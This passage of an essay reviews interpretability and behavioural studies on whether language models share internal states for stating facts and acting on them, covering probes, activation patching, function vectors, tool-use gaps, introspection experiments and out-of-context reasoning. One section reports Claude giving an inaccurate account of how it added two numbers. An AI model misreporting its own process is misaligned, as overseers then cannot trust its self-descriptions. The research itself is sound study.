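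Here $h_{\text{mid}}$ and $h_{\text{late}}$ are the states of the starting entity halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers, and $\lambda$ scales the extra term. Training treats $h_{\text{late}}$ as fixed, so it can reduce the extra term only by making $h_{\text{mid}}$ more like $h_{\text{late}}$. In effect, the model learns to make the information available at an earlier layer.

With $\lambda = 1$, chaining accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen-2.5-3B. The gains for two Llama models were smaller, from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. All four models still answered about 98% of the direct questions. The effect depends on where the term is applied. Applying it to the words just before the entity did not help, and applying it to two late layers helped only a little.

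These results support the routing explanation, but not a simple version of it in which facts are stored in late layers and need to move earlier. In a pilot that tested the opposite direction, the researchers trained layer 18 of Qwen-2.5-3B to resemble layer 11, and chaining accuracy still rose from 10.2% to 15.9%. That fits the finding that early states can also be useful in the middle layers, but it leaves open whether the training moves facts or helps in some other way. The method also leaves more than 80% of the questions unanswered, so most of the problem remains.

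### Badly routed or badly learned?

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) offer a different explanation in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*: ordinary fine-tuning mostly teaches a model which words go together. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for some animal, and taught the same facts in two ways. Some models were trained on plain statements, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. Others were trained on short puzzles that imply the fact without stating it. In a version with real names, London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green.

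These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Plain statements | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed questions | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Two facts combined | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The two models look the same if we only ask direct questions. But a model trained on the plain statements was about as likely to put "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". It had learned to associate the words with each other, but had learned little about how the statements related them.

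Zhang and colleagues then reset the weights in some layers at a time to their values before fine-tuning. In models trained on plain statements, the direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers. Resetting those layers made no difference to multiple choice or the reasoning tasks, which depended on the lowest third of the layers. In models trained on puzzles, the direct answers also depended on the lowest third. So whether one part of a network supports both reporting and using a fact may depend on how the network learned it.

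This need not conflict with the patching results. A patch could work with only a bare association between "embryo" and IGFBP3, if moving that association to an earlier layer leaves the model enough layers to look up a drug for IGFBP3. Zhang and colleagues also found that plain statements teach some usable knowledge, though weakly, and self-patching might be strengthening it.

The skill-only view can also explain the puzzle results. A model can't predict the colour of France's capital without using the fact that the capital is Paris, so training on the puzzles is practice at using the fact, and on this view the model got better at what it practised. The test was also small, with only twenty pairs of invented facts, and the advantage shrank with real ones. On questions that combine facts recently added to Wikipedia, training on puzzles gave a score of 74.6%, compared with 61.3% for training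 on plain statements.

### Defining a concept and applying it

Knowing a concept, such as what a haiku is, involves more than knowing one fact, because the concept applies to an unlimited number of cases. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that we can trust an exam that asks only a few questions about a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if a person or model treats $x$ as a correct use of a concept, and 0 otherwise, and let $f^*$ be the correct understanding. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that only people with the correct understanding can get entirely right. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets a whole keystone right but its $f$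 still differs from $f^*$. The name refers to the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Mancoridis and colleagues used a definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For those concepts, the models then had to classify examples, generate new ones, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o's failure to follow a rhyme scheme it had just explained comes from this study. The table shows how often the models went wrong:

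| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The classification scores in the original paper are twice as high because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that guessing would score 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes the results look worse than they are. That is a reasonable objection to the classification scores, but the post also halves the scores for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled.

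The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition is a doubtful keystone even for people. The study also has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues reply, with examples, that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes the models made. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition. This made only a modest difference to how well models did on further questions.

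Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell whether a model failed to apply a concept or the task was simply difficult. For example, a model asked to write a paradox about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity" could understand paradoxes but forget the dialogue. In the tests on biases, models had to judge whether a Reddit poster showed, for instance, the spotlight effect, and the correct answer was the majority view of three hired experts. Some of the models' errors may be cases on which reasonable people would disagree.

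Another of their tests needed no outside judges. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier answer about 32% of the time. A model with a mistaken but consistent idea of slant rhyme would pass this test, so GPT-4o's problem was not just that it had learned the wrong concept. The many-mechanisms view explains the contradictions naturally, since producing an example and judging one could easily use different mechanisms. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, contradicted themselves only about 2% of the time.

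The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun on newer ones. The closest thing is *Scaffolding the Strategist*, the experiment on competing sellers, which included GPT-5-mini. Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini identified the right principle in 37.0% of its answers and carried it out correctly in 18.5%. When it was told to state its principles, make predictions and then decide, both figures were 25.9%, and the paper describes the gap as closed.

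But the same paper's table lists a remaining gap of 14.8%. Most likely, seven of 27 answers had the right principle and seven had the right execution, but only three had both. If so, four answers stated the right principle without using it correctly, and another four got the right result without stating the right principle. The numbers are tiny, but they show why equal averages do not prove that a model uses what it states.

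### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

A model might also have a fact that it fails to report. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such hidden knowledge by comparing what a model generates with what a probe can read from its activations. They measured both on the same scale. Take all the pairs that consist of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question $q$, and let $S$ be any method of scoring answers. Then

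$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which } S \text{ scores the correct answer higher}}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

If $K_q = 1$, every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internal states gives a clearly higher average $K_q$ than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma-2-9B gave a probability of 0.76 to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, and almost none to "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked only three of them correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

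Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's average $K_q$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based method. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

But a probe can succeed without finding the fact itself. In the Volvo example, a probe that gave higher scores to answers containing a word from the question would also get all eight pairs right. On questions about spouses, a probe might do better by favoring names from the right country. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested the probe on different questions, which prevents it from learning the test answers during training but doesn't rule out its using such cues.

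It is also unclear whether hidden knowledge counts as using without reporting, since the model may not use the information the probe finds. Better evidence comes from another method in the same study, which asks the model whether a given answer is true. This always distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than the probability of generating the answer did, so the models could sometimes recognise an answer that they were unlikely to give. But saying "true" is also a kind of reporting, so the result shows a difference between two ways of reporting the same fact.

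People have a similar experience when a word is on the tip of their tongue, and hearing its first sound often brings it back. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried a similar cue on 16 open models by supplying the first token of the correct answer. When the answer had at least two tokens, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. A random first token made the models less accurate.

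The first token reveals part of the answer, so some of these corrections could be good guesses. To check, Sok and colleagues compared correct openings with incorrect ones of the same type to which the model had assigned the same probability. The models continued the correct openings more confidently. The models could also work out most of the corrected answers when they reasoned before answering, which suggests that they already had the facts.

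In current large models, failing to recall facts seems to be a bigger problem than never having learned them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model can answer four differently worded questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning before answering let the models tested recover 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly.

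The definitions account for some of this difference. A model encodes a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but knows it only if it succeeds on all four questions. A model with an independent 93% chance of success on each task and question would encode 99.5% of the facts but know only 75%. The finding that reasoning helps is more informative, because it comes from comparing the same questions with and without reasoning.

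### The reversal curse today

Calderon and colleagues asked four questions about each fact, two of them reversed. If the passage mentions Oasis and then the Boardwalk club, where they played their first gig, the direct question is where Oasis first played, and the reversed one is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues named models' trouble with such reversed questions the reversal curse, and it soon became a standard example of how shallow a model's knowledge can be.

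*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes a fact as $ARB$ and its reversal as $BR^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse of the relation $R$. For example, if Ann is Bob's mother, then Bob is Ann's child. Swapping only the names would make Bob Ann's mother, which is false, so a model that doesn't draw that conclusion has made no mistake.

The reversal curse is weaker now than in 2023, but Calderon and colleagues found that models still do worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. The models did equally well in both directions when they chose from a list of answers, and reasoning before answering helped especially on reversed questions. The failure therefore seems to come more from trouble producing the reversed fact than from not having it.

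Researchers can also reduce the curse by changing how models are trained. Most models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, but some learn by filling in blanks anywhere in a text, so they also practise predicting the start of a sentence from its end. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only if the training includes predicting the name that answers the reversed question. They found little sign inside the models of a single representation that served both directions, and the evidence better fitted a separate entry for each. A model like this can answer both questions about Oasis correctly without a shared state that explains both answers.

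## Whether telling and doing use the same internal parts

A model that answers both questions about Oasis correctly might rely on one internal state or on two separate entries, and we can't tell which from its answers. Some researchers have therefore looked inside models for the places that store facts and skills, and others for the parts that turn information into a statement or an action.

### Where models keep facts

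In 2022, Meng and colleagues edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and facts seemed to be stored in fairly specific parts of a model. Hase and colleagues cast doubt on this the following year by showing that a fact could also be changed by editing weights outside the part where it appeared to be stored.

Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, raised a different objection. They applied the same sort of editing to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun, and it worked too. Most speakers choose correctly without being able to state a rule. If researchers using this method find such skills in the same components as facts, they haven't found a store that contains only facts.

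Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked instead for directions in a model's weights that few texts rely on. A direction $v$ is a particular way of changing many weights at once. Once training has more or less finished, a small change of size $\epsilon$ in that direction affects the model's average error $L$ by approximately

$$L(\theta + \epsilon v) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, v^\top H v,$$

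where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $L$, and $v^\top H v$ is the curvature in direction $v$. If the curvature is high, even a small change does a lot of damage on average, which suggests that many texts depend on that direction. A memorised passage depends on directions that hardly any other text uses. Changing them ruins the passage but barely affects the average, so these directions look almost flat.

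The researchers estimated the curvature and removed the flattest directions. The models lost most of their ability to recite memorised passages and became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. But they could still find a fact in a passage supplied with the question, and they did about as well as before on logic problems.

Removing these parts of the weights seems to remove facts and leave skills intact, except that it also impairs arithmetic, which is a skill. The division seems to be between parts used for a few inputs and parts used for many. Arithmetic might depend on parts used for a few inputs because a model learns many sums one at a time, as children learn their times tables.

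In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2026) prompted 15 models to answer questions either quickly or after slow thought. They treated the quick answers as retrieved knowledge and the changes that slow thought made as reasoning, and concluded that knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But a quick answer can also involve reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" immediately, partly by way of an internal step representing "Texas". The result is therefore better evidence of a difference between quick and slow answering than of one between knowledge and reasoning.

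### Stored facts and reported facts

Knowing exactly where a model stores its facts would not settle whether it uses the same internal parts to report them and to act on them. The imaginary program with a table of cities stores its facts separately from its procedures, but it reads from the same table for both reporting and acting, which fits the shared-state view very well.

The experiment by Merullo and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because its two tasks differ in where the information comes from as well as in what the model has to do. Recalling a fact requires information stored in the weights, while solving a logic problem mostly requires information in the prompt. To separate reporting a fact from using it, researchers would have to remove part of the model, then compare how well it can state facts it learned in training with how well it can reason from them.

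### Showing a model a task and telling it

A user can get a model to name capital cities by telling it to, or by showing it examples, such as Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago. The difference is similar to that between learning from a rule and learning from practice. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the two kinds of prompt put a model into the same internal state.

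They used function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. A function vector is a list of numbers that makes a model perform a task when researchers add it to the residual stream, even if nothing in the prompt indicates the task. For a task shown by example, the method is as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts with good examples, keep the ones it gets right, and record each attention head's average output at the last token.
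2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Japan might go with Santiago. This hides the task.
3. In a shuffled run, replace one head's output with its average from the good prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Do this for every head, and choose the 20 with the largest effects across all the tasks.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of those 20 heads.

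If $A$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{j}$ is the average output of head $j$ on task $t$, the function vector is

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{j}.$$

Davidson and colleagues adapted this method to instructions. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with irrelevant text of about the same length and probability: strings of tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They tested the vectors on 50 simple tasks. In the best models, adding an instruction vector to a prompt with no instruction or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

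The two methods mostly picked out different heads. Their top 20 heads had seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random sets of 20 would share only about 0.4 heads on average. The top heads for instructions also changed little when the researchers used longer instructions or a different kind of irrelevant text, so the variation that Chen and colleagues found between circuits for a single task probably does not fully explain the low overlap.

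Adding both vectors at once usually improved accuracy more than adding either alone, as we would expect if they carried different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so at least some of the benefit came from the larger total change.

The researchers also built mixed vectors, using heads chosen for one kind of prompt and activations recorded from the other. Heads chosen for instructions carried information from examples fairly well, but heads chosen for examples were worse at carrying information from instructions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that learning from examples is more basic to language models, and that later training builds the ability to follow instructions partly out of heads that play a minor role in learning from examples. This fits the many-mechanisms view better than the idea of two completely separate routes.

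However, the model names a capital in response to both kinds of prompt and is never asked to say what the task is. The study therefore compares two ways of giving a model information about a task, while the functional-split view concerns whether the model then uses that information to perform the task or to describe it. A closer test would show a model some examples, ask it either to continue them or to state the rule, and compare the heads that matter for each.

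### Needing a calculator and calling one

Studies of tool-using models come closer to comparing what a model has registered with what it does. A model with a calculator has to decide whether to use it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. They asked each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model got any of the ten answers wrong. They then offered a calculator for the arithmetic and a search engine for the factual questions.

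The models' decisions about whether to call a tool didn't match their need for one on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of all the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when it was needed on 39.0%.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict from a model's activations whether it needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe has a direction, $w_{\text{need}}$ or $w_{\text{call}}$, along which it reads the activations. They compared the two directions with

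$$\cos(w_{\text{need}}, w_{\text{call}}) = \frac{w_{\text{need}} \cdot w_{\text{call}}}{\lVert w_{\text{need}} \rVert \, \lVert w_{\text{call}} \rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the Qwen models, the directions partly agreed in the middle layers on arithmetic. But in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model settles what to write next, they were nearly at right angles. The larger Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern, with values of −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions in its final layer.

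Cheng and colleagues infer that models often recognise that they need a tool but fail to act on it. They traced individual questions through two of the models and found that in the largest group of errors, the need probe was right but the model's action didn't match it.

Two probes tend to point in different directions when the things they predict are only weakly related, as needing the calculator and calling it were in these models. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed one and 31% of those where it didn't. The right angles between the probes therefore partly reflect this mismatch in behaviour. The mismatch can't fully explain them, because the same labels produced some agreement between the probes in the middle layers of the Qwen models.

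It is also unclear what the need probe detected. Some of the arithmetic problems were short sums and others were chains of up to 39 numbers. A probe that detected long or complicated problems would predict failure quite well, even if the model had no representation of its own limits. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is easier to see from the text of an arithmetic problem than from that of a factual question, and the need probe did worse on the factual questions.

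The researchers confirmed by steering that $w_{\text{call}}$ affects behaviour. Pushing the activations along this direction reversed between 94.5% and 100% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic in the two models they tested. They didn't run this test with $w_{\text{need}}$ because, they argue, no output faithfully shows what a model has internally recognised, so their evidence about need remains correlational.

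### What a probe can't show

Cheng and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they needed a tool. The table compares how closely these yes-or-no answers and the models' ordinary tool calls matched their actual need for a tool on arithmetic. The scale runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The tool-call figures are calculated from the researchers' counts of each kind of decision.

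| Model | Answers about need | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.23 | −0.07 |

On the same scale, the need probe scored above 0.4 across large parts of most of the models. So the models neither stated nor acted on most of the information the probe could detect. "Knowing-doing gap" is therefore a misleading name if "knowing" suggests something the model could have stated.

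A probe shows that someone with the right answers to train on can read information from a model, but not that the model uses that information. Cheng and colleagues let the need probe decide whether Qwen3-8B should call the calculator, which cut its mismatches on new problems from 41.6% to 9.4%. This is a useful way to control a model, but the probe is making a decision that the model often got wrong on its own.

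Unexpectedly, once a model had answered the yes-or-no question, it usually acted in line with its answer. On arithmetic, its decision contradicted its answer in only 2–20% of cases, depending on the model, and for Qwen3-8B, asking the question changed almost half of the decisions. The answer most likely guided the decision because it had become part of the text the model was reading, so this result is not evidence that telling and doing share a state inside the model.

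### Missed medical emergencies

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a medical task. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short cases, 144 of which involved a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The model's responses flagged 45.1% of the hazards, while a probe trained on its activations scored 98.2%. The researchers conclude that what the model knows and what it does differ by 53 percentage points.

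But the two percentages measure different things. The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case. The model's score is the share of hazards it flags, which depends on its threshold for flagging. A model could rank every hazard above every harmless case and still flag only the worst half of the hazards. Its AUROC would then be 100% and its detection rate 50%, only because its threshold was high.

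The marking also made the model look worse than it was. A program searched the responses for key phrases and often missed third-person advice, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better program, the detection rate rose to 72.9%, removing more than half of the apparent gap.

The probe could have earned part of its headline score by telling invented cases from real messages. A doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that could detect only this difference would have an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe did better, but it scored at least 95% in every layer, including the early ones, where a model has done little more than process the words.

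Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model. They calculated the average difference between its activations for the hazards it caught and those it missed, then added this difference to its activations while it responded. The strongest version corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. This direction in the activations therefore had some influence on the output, but most of the errors remained.

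Flagging a hazard is a way of reporting it. The gap that remains after these corrections is like the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues looked for, which a model encodes but doesn't output. This gap is not direct evidence of whether a model can output information and fail to use it.

### Testing one representation in both roles

Swapping activations is more informative than probing because it shows how the model uses them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study in which Claude mistook a Spanish passage for French but continued it in Spanish, Gurnee and colleagues also tested which part of a concept's representation affects reports and which part affects reasoning.

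Researchers recorded how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented various concepts and split each representation into a word part (the closest match they could build from a few of their word vectors) and a remainder. The word part typically held only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it replied, they replaced one part of the item's representation with the same part of a different item's. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the word parts, and in 5% when they swapped only the remainders.

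The results for reasoning were similar. In questions with a hidden step, like the one about the animal that spins webs, swapping the word part of the hidden concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. Much of that 28% seems to have come from later layers rebuilding the word part, because it fell to 6% when the researchers kept the word part from changing.

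A small part of the representation, identified by its link with speech, also accounted for most of the representation's effect on reasoning. This is some of the best evidence for the shared-state view. But the two experiments used different concepts, and naming a sport the model has just picked is different from reporting a fact it learned in training.

Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the ten strongest word vectors at each token position, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. The heaviest version of this deletion reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step almost to zero. It had little effect on classifying sentiment, finding an answer in a passage, or answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

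The damaged model did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at answering trivia questions from memory, so the damage seems to have affected reporting facts as well as using them. It seems to have impaired producing a correct answer more than recognising one, which is not the same distinction as reporting versus using. It also made maths problems much harder to answer directly than to solve in writing, presumably because a model that writes down its intermediate results doesn't have to hold them in its activations.

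### How Claude adds

A model can also describe a method correctly and use a different one. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once. One pathway estimates that the total is around 92. Another uses only the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

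The model's explanation that it carried the 1 describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the way the model had just added them. The example therefore doesn't simply show a split between telling and doing. Cyclists make the same kind of mistake when they say that they turn left by turning the handlebars left. They first steer slightly to the right, mostly without ever having noticed, so that they lean into the bend.

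The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing sums in a single pass. Nothing in its training forced the two to agree. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can lack knowledge of how it computes. It is much weaker evidence of a split in the model's knowledge of arithmetic, since the model might use the carrying method whenever it writes out the steps.

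Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives four conditions that a description must meet to count as awareness of an internal state:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the model doesn't work out the description by reading what it has already written.
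- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has registered that it is in the state, and isn't just putting the state's content into words.

Claude's account of how it added the numbers is inaccurate. The account probably isn't grounded in how it actually added them either, because the model would presumably have described the school method no matter how it had reached 95.

### What controls reports of internal states

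To test whether models ever meet these conditions, Lindsey added a concept's activations to a model's residual stream and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Given a vector for all-caps text, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the vector was added at the right layer and strength.

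In another experiment, Lindsey made the model begin its reply with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model said that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for bread beforehand, the model said that it had meant to say it. Injection affected this answer most at an earlier layer than the one where the model best detected injected thoughts, which suggests that a model has several ways of monitoring its states.

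*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, produces such reports. The paper identifies a group of "gate" features, active by default, that push the model to answer "No" when asked whether it detects anything. An injected concept activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes".

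When the researchers reset the gates to their usual level during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they also started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a concept, resetting the gates reduced its success at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model had largely kept the information about which concept it was, but reported detecting one much less often. This is half of a double dissociation between two parts of a single report, saying that a concept is present and naming it.

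Later training affects the gates. Before that training, the model claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards it made no false claims, but it also missed most of the injections. Macar and colleagues then removed the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests. At one injection strength, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose only from 0% to 7.3%. The trained model could evidently have reported many more of the injections than it did.

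In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a comparable division in three smaller models. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or at none, and asked the model which token it was. In trials with an injection, the models named the right token 44–66% of the time on average. A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether a model named any token, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which token it named.

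The researchers then combined activations from two runs, taking those of the middle-layer heads from a run with an injection at one token and those of the later heads from a run with an injection at another. The models named the token from the later heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the token from the middle-layer heads' run in 3–5%. But restoring the middle-layer heads to their normal state suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried a location. Zou and colleagues note that the separation is incomplete because both groups of heads affect how often a model reports anything.

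Macar and colleagues found that disabling whole layers of attention hardly affected detection, whereas Zou and colleagues traced detection to attention heads. The difference may come from the tasks. To say which of ten tokens has changed, a model has to carry information from that token to the end of the prompt, and only attention can do this. Zou and colleagues also chose their 32 heads for their combined effect, so they could find heads that matter together even if none matters much alone.

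These studies concern a model's knowledge of itself. An injected vector for bread is neither true nor false, and noticing it is different from knowing that Dallas is in Texas. A model could be very bad at describing its own states and still use one representation of Texas for everything it says and infers about Dallas. It could also describe its states well but use separate representations of Texas for what it says and what it infers.

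Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people. The features that lead it to decline are active unless features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model therefore says which sport Michael Jordan played but declines to guess for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially activated the features for familiar names, it invented an answer for Batkin. So whether a model reports a fact depends partly on a mechanism that doesn't contain the fact, and damage to that mechanism could look like lost knowledge. It is unclear whether the same default would also stop a model from using a fact that it declines to state.

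## Whether training on statements changes behaviour, and the reverse

If stating a fact and acting on it were unrelated skills, training a model in one would leave the other unchanged. Some researchers have tested this by training a model only on statements and observing what it does. Others have trained a model only on a behaviour and asked it to describe that behaviour.

When training on statements changes a model's behaviour, or training on behaviour changes its statements, researchers call it out-of-context reasoning. A training document has influenced the model's response to a prompt with no obvious connection to that document, and the information comes from the weights rather than the prompt. In stricter tests, the model must also respond without first writing out any reasoning.

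### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) introduced a test of whether training on statements changes behaviour, using seven invented chatbots. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots (for example, that Pangolin answers in German) but gave it no examples of their answers. They then asked it in English how Pangolin would answer a question, and it passed if it replied in German.

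Training on 300 copies of each description had almost no effect on behaviour. The model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. Training on 300 paraphrases instead raised this to 17%. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them.

A description can also help a model discover a behaviour that it then keeps for other reasons. In another of their experiments, reinforcement learning gave LLaMA-7B a small reward for positive film reviews and a much larger one for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. A model that had read about Pangolin soon wrote in German 88% of the time, while a model that had not read about it never discovered the larger reward. Afterwards the first model tended to write in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. With practice, the behaviour had stopped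 depending on the description, much as Anderson's learner driver stops needing the sentence about the clutch.

### Statements against examples

Nothing in the training text contradicted the description of Pangolin. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested whether statements still affect a model's behaviour when it has also been trained on examples that conflict with them.

Researchers trained Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant refused all questions about medical problems, such as an infected ear, but answered questions about broken objects, such as a chair. Refusals began with "Sorry" and answers with "Sure". The training text also included statements about other body parts and objects, which never came up in the conversations. For two body parts and two objects, the statements were that the assistant should give advice, and for two more of each, that it should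 refuse. If hips were one of the body parts marked for advice, the model would refuse a question about a hip if it followed the pattern in the conversations, and answer it if it followed the statements.

Let $p_D$ be the probabilities from a model trained on the conversations alone and $p_M$ those from a model trained on the statements as well. For each body part or object, the effect of the statements is

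$$s\left(\log\frac{p_M(\text{Sure})}{p_M(\text{Sorry})} - \log\frac{p_D(\text{Sure})}{p_D(\text{Sorry})}\right),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the statements recommend giving advice and −1 if they recommend refusing. The effect is positive if the statements moved the model in the direction they recommend.

Over 20 training runs, the average effect was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94), so the statements did influence behaviour, but only slightly. An effect of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise the chance of "Sure" from 1% to just under 2%. The paper overstates this by comparing the effect to a rise from 1% to 3%.

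The model might simply have learned to associate words. If "hip" often appears near words about giving advice, a question about hips could make "Sure" more likely even if the model hadn't understood any statement. Meinke and Evans checked for this with a second task, where models wrote short profiles of teachers. In the examples, teachers from European countries were 80% male and teachers from African countries 80% female, or the reverse. The statements said that in another country, such as Italy, nearly all teachers were women, or nearly all were men.

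The researchers then removed the words that a model could match. In one version they asked about a teacher from the country's capital, which the statements hadn't mentioned. In another, the statements named only large cities, and the test named the country. In a third, the statements used words like "men" and "women", so that "male" and "female" never appeared with the country. The effects, on the same scale as before, were as follows:

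| Version | GPT-3, 0.4 billion weights | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Test on capitals | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Statements name only cities | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Statements avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.06 |

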